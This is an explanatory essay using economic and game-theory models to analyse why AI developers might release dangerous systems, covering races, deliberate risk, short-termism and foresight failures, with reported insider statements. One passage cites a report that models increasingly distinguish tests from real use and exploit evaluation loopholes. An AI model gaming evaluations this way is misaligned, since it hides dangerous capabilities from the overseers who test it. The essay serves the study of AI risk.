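# Why AI Developers Might Cause a Catastrophe: Deliberate Risk-Taking, Races, Short-Term Planning and Failures of Foresight

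## Four explanations for the same danger

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI systems bring about mass death, human extinction, a permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. Much of that risk depends on frontier developers, the small number of companies or state programmes that build the most capable AI systems and decide how long to test them and whether to release them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10%. The threshold for a catastrophe was well short of extinction, for example more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The panel assigned most of the responsibility to frontier developers and the bodies that govern them.

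In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), a mathematical model of AI races, uses the statement as an epigraph. There are four common explanations for why developers might still build and release a dangerous system: they knowingly take the risk, competition forces them to take it, they plan for the short term, or they fail to see the danger in time.

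### One release, told four ways

Suppose a company has just trained its most capable model. In week six of a ten-week testing plan, the safety team has found nothing alarming, but its tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon are inconclusive. The company releases the model anyway. This case is hypothetical but close to real ones. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies released models in 2025, with extra safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

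Suppose first that the executives are taking a deliberate risk. They believe there is a serious chance of catastrophe, perhaps one in fifty, but go ahead because the expected medical advances and profits seem to justify it. They may find this gamble attractive only because other people would bear most of the harm. The test is whether they would still release the model if the company had to bear all the harm itself. If they would, they are still gambling, but on terms they would accept for themselves.

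A race could also force the same release. In a race, developers are rewarded for being ahead of rivals, and safety work takes time or resources. Suppose a competitor plans to launch within the month, and customers and investors will go to whoever is first. The executives would much rather finish the tests, but they release anyway. The race explains their decision if they would have waited had there been no rivals.

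The danger may also come from short-termism, which means giving later harms and benefits less weight than one's own considered interests or duties would justify. A company earns revenue from a model this quarter, while the harm might take years to appear, by which time other people will be running the company. The test is whether the company would still release the model if it gave later years the weight that its considered interests and duties call for, which need not be the same for every year.

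In the most innocent version, the executives sincerely but wrongly believe that the model is safe. Bengio and colleagues write that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release. A foresight failure is a decision to go ahead because the company did not predict the danger, whether or not anyone could have. The company would not have gone ahead if it had known the true risk.

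A "no" on any of these tests means that the factor was necessary to the decision, because without it the model would have stayed in testing. Several answers can be "no" at once, as an example shows. Suppose that finishing the tests would cost the company $6 billion in lost business, or only $1 billion if it had no rival. A disaster would do $4 trillion of harm, but the company would bear only $400 billion of that, its entire value. The executives put the chance of a disaster at 2% when it is really 10%, and they count the harm at half its size because it is years away. Suppose also that finishing the tests would remove the danger entirely, so the company waits whenever the loss it expects from a disaster exceeds the cost of waiting.

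| What changes | Cost of waiting ($bn) | Expected loss, as the company counts it ($bn) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2% × 400 × ½ = 4 | Release |
| The company bears all the harm | 6 | 2% × 4,000 × ½ = 40 | Wait |
| It has no rivals | 1 | 2% × 400 × ½ = 4 | Wait |
| It gives later years full weight | 6 | 2% × 400 = 8 | Wait |
| It knows the true risk | 6 | 10% × 400 × ½ = 20 | Wait |

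Any one of the four changes would have stopped the release, so it makes no sense to ask which cause was the real one. (This is also part of why it is so hard to estimate each cause's share.) In other cases, no single change is enough. If waiting cost $50 billion with a rival and $5 billion without one, the company would release the model even if any one of the changes in the table were made alone. Yet a company that had no rivals *and* bore all the harm would wait, because its expected loss of $40 billion would exceed the $5 billion cost of waiting. Showing that no single change stops the release therefore doesn't rule out any of the four causes, and the changes also have to be tested in combination.

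### Cost, time and chance

The $3.6 trillion of harm to outsiders in this example is an externality, a cost of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. Pollution is the usual example, where a factory owner keeps the profit and the neighbours breathe the smoke. An AI catastrophe is an unusual externality because the developer may be among the victims. Tan builds the model around this possibility and finds that self-interest still doesn't make developers cautious enough. If two racers would each lose an amount D in a catastrophe, their combined loss is 2D. A racer that fully counts its own loss but not the other's therefore deploys sooner than would be best for the pair.

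A discount rate measures how much less a decision-maker values an outcome for each year it lies in the future. At 5% a year, a harm fourteen years away counts about half as much as the same harm today. Societies have discount rates too, and Karbowski describes the social rate as the rate at which a society will put off consumption now in return for more later. A company's rate can differ from society's, and a gap between the two may indicate short-termism.

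The 2% chance in the example applies to one release, but companies release models repeatedly. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even small hazard rates add up over the years. At a steady 2% a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 98% for the first year but only about 67% for twenty years (0.98^20).

A hazard rate can affect decisions in the same way as a discount rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the mathematician John Nash with the observation that a repeated game with a fixed chance of ending after each round is equivalent to one in which the players discount later rounds at a fixed rate. Someone who sees a 5% chance each year that everything ends has a reason to count next year's gains at 95% of their value, even if they are not impatient. Heavy discounting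 is therefore not proof of short-termism by itself, because it may reflect a belief about danger.

### Two kinds of race

The explanation based on rivalry also uses the idea of an equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for everyone in it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model, built at the research organisation RAND, in which the same rules can produce two quite different races. Two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. The winner receives A and the runner-up B. If both choose the same pace, each has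 an even chance of winning; if only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the catastrophic risk.

The structure fits two companies just as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner's prize is 10, the runner-up's is 2, and the careful side's chance of winning is one in four. With a small shared cost, c = 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Company 1's first in each cell.

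| | Company 2 is careful | Company 2 cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Company 1 cuts corners** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Company 2 is careful, Company 1 earns 7 by cutting corners and 6 by being careful. If Company 2 cuts corners, Company 1 earns 5 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. Company 1 therefore does better by cutting corners whatever Company 2 does. Company 2 reasons the same way, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to testify against each other. Its only equilibrium is the one where both companies cut corners. A promise to be careful achieves little, since each company gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it.

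Now raise the shared cost to c = 3 and leave everything else alone.

| | Company 2 is careful | Company 2 cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Company 1 cuts corners** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A company now does better to be careful if its rival is careful (6 against 5), but still does better to cut corners if its rival cuts corners (3 against 1). There are two equilibria, and both companies prefer the careful one. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. The economist Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper about saving for the future, distinguishes it from the many-player prisoner's dilemma. The RAND model switches between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game where c equals (½ − x)(A − B), which is 2 with these numbers.

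An assurance game offers more hope of restraint than a prisoner's dilemma, but companies may still cut corners. If Company 1 thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will hold back, being careful yields 3.5 on average and cutting corners yields 4, so it cuts corners. It must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back before being careful is the better choice. Restraint is harder to sustain with more players. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, describes Sen's version for many players, in which restraint is the best choice only if all the others restrain themselves. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

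In the right-hand columns of both tables, where the rival is cutting corners, a company gains 2 by joining in (5 instead of 3, then 3 instead of 1). Tripling the cost of catastrophe doesn't change this gain, because both companies bear that cost either way. Tan derives a similar result for a race already under way, where the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the decision whether to wait, and calls it the cancellation effect. Tan adds that the effect holds whatever the racers' discount rates, so a developer could fail the no-rivals test even while giving the future all the weight it deserves. But the cancellation assumes that one careless developer brings on the whole cost, which Abraham and colleagues list among their model's limits. If a second careless developer made catastrophe more likely, some of c would affect the decision again.

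*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a threshold for deciding which table describes AI. It sets the value of nobody building superhuman AI at zero, the value of winning the race at W and the badness of doom at D. If the rival holds back, building has a negative expected value once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. In both models, the players act on the danger as they perceive it. Two developers who underrate the risk will therefore behave as if they were in the first table when they are really in the second. An observer would see a race, though the deeper fault was a failure of foresight.

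### An earlier division of the ground

The four explanations here are easy to confuse with the four categories in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), one of which also uses the word "race". Those categories, with their causes in parentheses, are malicious use (intentional), AI race (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Variants of the scheme are still in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, but acknowledges that many real risks combine several causal pathways or fit no category cleanly.

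Two of the four causes in the 2023 scheme are not about a developer's choice. The "intentional" cause is a person who wants to do harm, such as a terrorist with a pathogen, whereas a developer who takes a deliberate risk hopes that no harm will follow. The "internal" cause lies in the AI system itself, which is hard to control if it is more intelligent than its makers. Neither of the other two causes, "race" and "accident", matches a single explanation, because Hendrycks and colleagues grouped disasters by the conditions that produce them and not by what would have changed the decision.

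Their chapter on races includes deliberate risk-taking. They imagine military leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of AI weapons if they go ahead and a 99% chance of losing a war if they refrain, and who accept the 10%. The chapter also includes short-term planning. They argue that firms under intense competition put quick gains ahead of long-term outcomes, and one of their examples is an internal email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, warned that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. The email shows both the hurry caused by rivalry and the discounting of later harm.

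"Accident" covers an equally mixed set of cases. That chapter includes thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that turned out to cause severe birth defects, where a better forecast would have mattered. It also includes the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA already had some evidence of potentially fatal flaws when it launched the shuttle in 1986, and the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by then. A third case is the first test of a nuclear weapon. A Manhattan Project scientist had calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer thought the calculation was probably wrong but remained deeply worried, and the team was still arguing about it on the day of the detonation. They went ahead despite having seen the danger, so the case is closer to deliberate risk-taking than to a failure of foresight.

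## Choosing to accept a chance of catastrophe

The scientists at the first nuclear test had a war to win. But a developer with no rivals, good information and everyone's interests at heart might also accept a chance of catastrophe, if the gains were large enough. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how large a chance that might be. (The journal version followed in 2024, and Jones has since turned to how much to spend on safety.)

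### Growth against extinction

Jones imagines a planner who wants the best for everyone. Using advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but each year of use carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors consume c forever.

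In this model, the planner picks T to maximize e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, a person gets from consuming c a year, and death counts as zero. Population size and the discount rate, which measures the planner's impatience, only scale the whole expression, so neither affects when the planner stops.

One more year of AI adds g × c to each person's consumption. That is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The extra year also brings a chance δ of losing u(c). The planner should stop when the gain and the loss are equal, which means when

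u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States, a typical value for a year of life is $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money benefits them less. The right side is the growth that AI produces per unit of extinction risk. Jones sets growth at 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, and the risk at 1% a year, a figure he calls "completely made up". The right side is then 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10.

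How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If c is consumption relative to today's level, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which is a 55-fold rise in consumption (e⁴). If consumption grows 10% a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

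Economists measure the curvature of utility with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. The planner stops at that point, after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If γ is 3, the accepted risk is 2%.

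The best running time is just as sensitive to the yearly risk, which is a made-up number. Under logarithmic utility, doubling that risk from 1% to 2% lowers the ratio to 5, below the current value of 6, and the planner goes from running the AI for 40 years to never switching it on.

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when AI is adopted and asks how high that risk could be before adoption stopped being worthwhile. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

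| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth would raise it only from 6 to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, that gain would justify a risk of at most one in seven. But ordinary growth would deliver about half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%.

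Longer life is not subject to the ceiling because it adds whole years of utility instead of increasing the utility of each year. Jones describes such gains as being "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern how long people live. When lifespans can increase, caring more about the future can make a planner accept more risk. With γ = 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the limit for infinite consumption from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double.

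Jones notes that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and by their standards all these limits are too high.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Jones's planner cannot wait for AI to become safer before using it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) focuses on whether to wait. He compares building superintelligence (roughly, AI that far exceeds human abilities) to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas opponents often liken it to Russian roulette. The patient may die during surgery, but refusing it isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most diseases and even ageing.

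Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. His calculation gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent from being born.

His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch stopped ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This threshold is so high mainly because the model assumes such long lives after success. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would be 33%.

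The next model allows for delay. Safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate r, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400). Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that one should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). For a starting risk of 50%, it gives these results:

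| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Long delays make sense only if the starting risk is high and progress on safety is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is very fast, the safety work is soon done, so a long delay is unnecessary.

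Bostrom then adds discounting, quality of life and risk aversion to his model. Discounting future years at 3% delays the optimal launch, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. A better quality of life after launch brings it forward. If the improvement is large enough, discounting brings it forward too, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. Risk aversion about years of life favors more delay, but Bostrom uses a mild value, γ = 0.26, from research in health economics. In the simple now-or-never model, that would lower the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%. So Jones seems more cautious than Bostrom, but they disagree less than the gap between their numbers would imply, since Jones too finds large risks acceptable when the benefit is longer life.

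Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is based on a model with two phases, before and after developers are able to build AGI. In the first phase, safety researchers have to use weaker systems, while in the second they can test AGI itself and use it to help them. Bostrom therefore expects rapid safety progress for weeks or months after the capability arrives, slower gains for about a year, and then diminishing returns. This makes a pause most useful just after the capability arrives, and in the model it usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, it is better to hurry through the first phase to reach those gains sooner.

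Bostrom also considers a case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is and tests give imperfect evidence. The best plan is then to launch if the system keeps passing tests and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. This plan is useful only if the developer is free to act on the results. Bostrom observes that the leading developers are at most a few months apart, which leaves little time for even the brief pause he favours. He makes no policy recommendation and warns that a badly run pause could shift the work to less scrupulous developers.

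### Whose interests, and whose consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what people care about. Many want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and few would trade that for a longer life. Häggström thinks most people would probably refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

Bostrom has replied to similar objections that the person-affecting view is not his final position but one view among several in a "moral parliament". He works out its implications separately, as he did for the opposite view in earlier papers. He also argues that the person-affecting view is closer to how governments behave, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. He thinks love of family could lead grandparents to want a delay for their grandchildren's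 sake and young people to want haste for their parents' sake.

The point about governments is weaker than it looks, because a government can care much less about the year 3000 than about next year and still care about extinction. Even a little concern for the future changes the results a lot. In the case above with a 50% starting risk and a 10% yearly reduction, if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, the delay grows from 9 years to nearly 20 and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%.

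Another objection is that the now-or-never formula averages years of life across people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could stand for the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, the formula would justify a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% their 1,400 years, because the average would be 56 years and the alternative is 40. Hardly anyone would compare such a launch to an operation for the patients' benefit.

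Critics also complain that Bostrom gives too little attention to other ways of extending life, such as medical research without superintelligence. He does model a sharp fall in death rates before superintelligence is launched, and this makes the optimal delay before launch longer. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, and the case for launching quickly depends heavily on that likelihood.

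Häggström's most direct complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon asks the patient for before operating. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, because he can publish a startling conclusion and then, when challenged, say that it was only a calculation.

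### When the gamblers are not the ones who pay

Jones's planner adds up everyone's gains and losses, but a company decides based on its own. The company in the earlier example is worth $400 billion and could cause a disaster costing the world $4 trillion in total. Suppose a successful release would earn it $20 billion and bring customers and others a further $60 billion. If the probability of disaster is p, anyone who gains G from success and loses L from disaster breaks even when (1 − p) × G = p × L, so the break-even risk is G/(G + L).

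| | The company | Everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from success ($bn) | 20 | 80 |
| Loss from disaster ($bn) | 400 | 4,000 |
| Break-even risk | 4.8% | 2.0% |

If the real risk is 3%, the company can expect to gain about $7 billion by going ahead, while the world as a whole can expect to lose about $42 billion. The company has no rival, and nobody in it has made a mistake or acted out of impatience.

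The gap exists because the company gets 25% of the gain but bears only 10% of the loss. If outsiders stood to gain $280 billion instead of $60 billion, the break-even risk for everyone combined would be 7%, and the company would be too careful. So a private decision is reckless only when the developer's share of the benefits exceeds its share of the harm. That is likely in the worst catastrophes, where an executive can lose only their own life and fortune while billions of other people lose theirs.

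A gamble with a positive expected value overall can still be bad for some of the people it affects. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. No launch date suits everyone, so any developer that picks one imposes it on people who would have preferred another.

The delay formula suggests that developers' own fear of death could make them less careful. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. A selfish person who expects to live another 40 years has a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of delay, and so should launch once the risk is down to 19%. An impartial planner who wants only that humanity survives would replace that personal death rate with the rate at which other dangers threaten human extinction. If that rate is 0.1% a year, the planner should wait until the risk is just under 1%.

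This holds only if the selfish person expects AI to extend their own life. If it won't, m₀ and m₁ are equal and the threshold drops to zero, so anyone who cares only about staying alive should wait for as long as waiting reduces the risk. Money is a weak reason to take the risk, at least by Jones's reasoning, because people who are already rich gain little from more of it. An impartial planner isn't always more cautious than a selfish person. Bostrom's planner is impartial among people now alive and accepts the same 19%, and Jones's more patient planner accepts over 90% when lifespans double. So selfish people take bigger risks than an impartial planner if they hope for a much longer life and the planner cares strongly about humanity's survival.

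### What insiders say they believe

In 2023 the heads of the leading companies called AI an extinction risk but didn't say how likely they thought it was. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Elon Musk, who also runs a company building frontier models, has put the risk at up to 20%.

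Statements from staff became much blunter in September 2026. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had trained models since July after doing similar work at OpenAI. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

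Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is closer to a failure of foresight. He said Anthropic's staff understand the danger well but believe they must develop advanced AI first because no rival would act as responsibly.

People still working at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, another team leader there, said concern increases with seniority. Marks said companies carry on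 anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. On September 13, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Some people have knowingly accepted this risk when joining an AI developer. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board on September 9 and wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment. Others have left. Milmo (2026) reported on October 4, in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*, that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit because the company's "culture is broken".

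### What a stated probability can prove

If these people mean what they say, they are aware of the general danger, though they may still misjudge a particular model. Their sincerity is disputed. Some readers took Hubinger's post for fear-based marketing because it came weeks before a planned share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon claimed the opposite, that executives sound sensible in the press and more frightened in private. Hubinger and others had held such views for years, which counts against the marketing theory but doesn't make their numbers accurate. Axios points out that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

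The figures also refer to different things. Hubinger's is the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, whereas Amodei's covers any very bad outcome and sets no date. Neither is the chance that the speaker's own company causes the disaster, or the amount by which the risk would fall if that company stopped. Somebody deciding whether to go ahead needs to know that last amount. Someone who tells a journalist "10%" is taking a terrible gamble if they believe the risk would be 2% without their company, but if they believe it would be 12%, they believe they are making the world safer.

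A high estimate of the chance of catastrophe is good evidence that someone is knowingly taking part in something dangerous, but it doesn't show why. The reasons Coxon and Marks describe have more to do with rivals than with curing diseases or getting rich. A better clue to motive is how a company responds to a limit that would bind every developer. Developers who go ahead only because others would should welcome such a limit, while those who think the risk is worth taking in itself should resist it.

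The evidence on that is mixed. Pachocki called racing forward at all costs "absurd", but the New York legislator Alex Bores points out that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Forlini (2026) criticised Coxon for not saying what anyone should do, although one of Coxon's posts suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Amodei expressed agreement with Coxon, but the day before his CNN interview he had written that pacing doesn't mean halting the training of new models.

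### If not us, someone worse

The belief Coxon attributes to Anthropic is an old argument for doing dangerous work: if careful people abstain, someone worse will build the technology anyway. Governments reason the same way. On the day Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a careful case for working at a company that builds risky AI when he joined Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there. But he feels worse about a world without Anthropic than one with it, because a safety-minded company at the frontier can show others how to test for danger, share evidence of it and support regulation. He weighs these benefits against the company's part in speeding up the race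 and building risky systems. He concludes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He also thinks that one person's work there could be worthwhile even if the company did harm overall.

Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much the careful company's entry speeds up everyone else. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 12% if the company stays out. If it enters, it has a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence first, at a risk of only 6%. The overall risk then falls to 10% (a third of 6% plus two-thirds of 12%). But competing with another strong company may make every developer hurry. If that raises each developer's risk by a fifth, the overall risk is back at 12%. If it raises each risk by a quarter, the overall risk is 12.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

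The people best placed to judge these numbers also have incentives that could bias them. Carlsmith mentions his new employer's shares and the influence of colleagues' opinions, and says he will try to make sure he can afford to leave. Every company that thinks it is more careful than the rest can also make the same argument. If three developers each enter because they believe they are the safest, at least two of them are mistaken, and all three are now competing.

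## How racing to be first lowers safety

How much danger each new competitor adds depends on how far developers will cut their precautions to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of that choice. The paper was published as a journal article in 2016, and several later models build on it.

### What a lead is worth

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it would go with no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took. With probability 1 − s there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

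A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds a rival winning safely. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In this model, a team with no rivals would choose full safety because it would gain nothing from speed. All the risk therefore comes from racing. The teams are not impatient or mistaken about the danger, and they would not take the risk for its own sake.

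Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Its chance of success would then be just under s − Δ. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets 1 − e times the leader's chance of success. Accepting defeat is at least as good when

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ,

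which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e.

If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 without being overtaken, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, but it has no reason to do so because losing is already worth 0.4 to it (half of 0.8).

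With a lead of only 0.05, the leader ends up at a safety level of just 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If it tried to stay at 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.75. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.75 to the second team, while losing would be worth only 0.4. The leader would then have to cut its own safety, and the two teams would keep undercutting each other until the leader was down to 0.1. At that level, the race is worth 0.1 to the leader and 0.05 to the second team. If both had taken full precautions, the same team would have won, and the race would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the second team.

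The table gives the chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity.

| Enmity | Lead of 0.05 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 60% |

Companies can have high enmity without hating each other, because if the winner takes the whole market, even a company that wishes its rivals well has a lot to lose. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply this to a pledge by AI companies to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If every company pledged half and cared about those causes as much as about its own profits, the effective enmity would fall by half. For a lead of 0.2, that could reduce the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, as in the table's first two rows.

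These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so a very close race nearly always ends in one. A real technology might be fairly safe even with careless developers. The model also assumes that any increase in safety slows a team down, but some precautions make a product more reliable and may help a company win customers. The more often that is true, the less a race threatens safety.

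### More teams and more knowledge

When capabilities are public, extra teams increase the risk by shrinking the lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). That is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Adding teams increases the danger even if no team knows who is ahead. Suppose teams don't know their own capabilities either, so they all choose the same safety level and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team's own carelessness does harm only if that team wins, which is less likely when there are more teams. As teams are added, the gain from cutting safety stays the same while the expected harm falls, so each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en),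 up to a maximum of 1.

Teams that know nothing about their own capabilities may seem unrealistic. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that position in 2013, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

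| Range of capabilities (μ) | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The range μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 0.5, even the weakest team could beat the strongest by dropping its precautions. When μ is 5, precautions rarely affect who wins, and the risk is much lower.

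Going from two teams to five usually raises the risk, often by a lot. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take chances, and the best of five teams is rarely weak, so the risk falls from 3% to 1%.

In this table, learning where they stand in the race never makes teams safer. When teams without this information already take full precautions, learning that they are far ahead cannot make them more careful, but learning that they are weak or that a rival is close behind gives them a new reason to cut corners.

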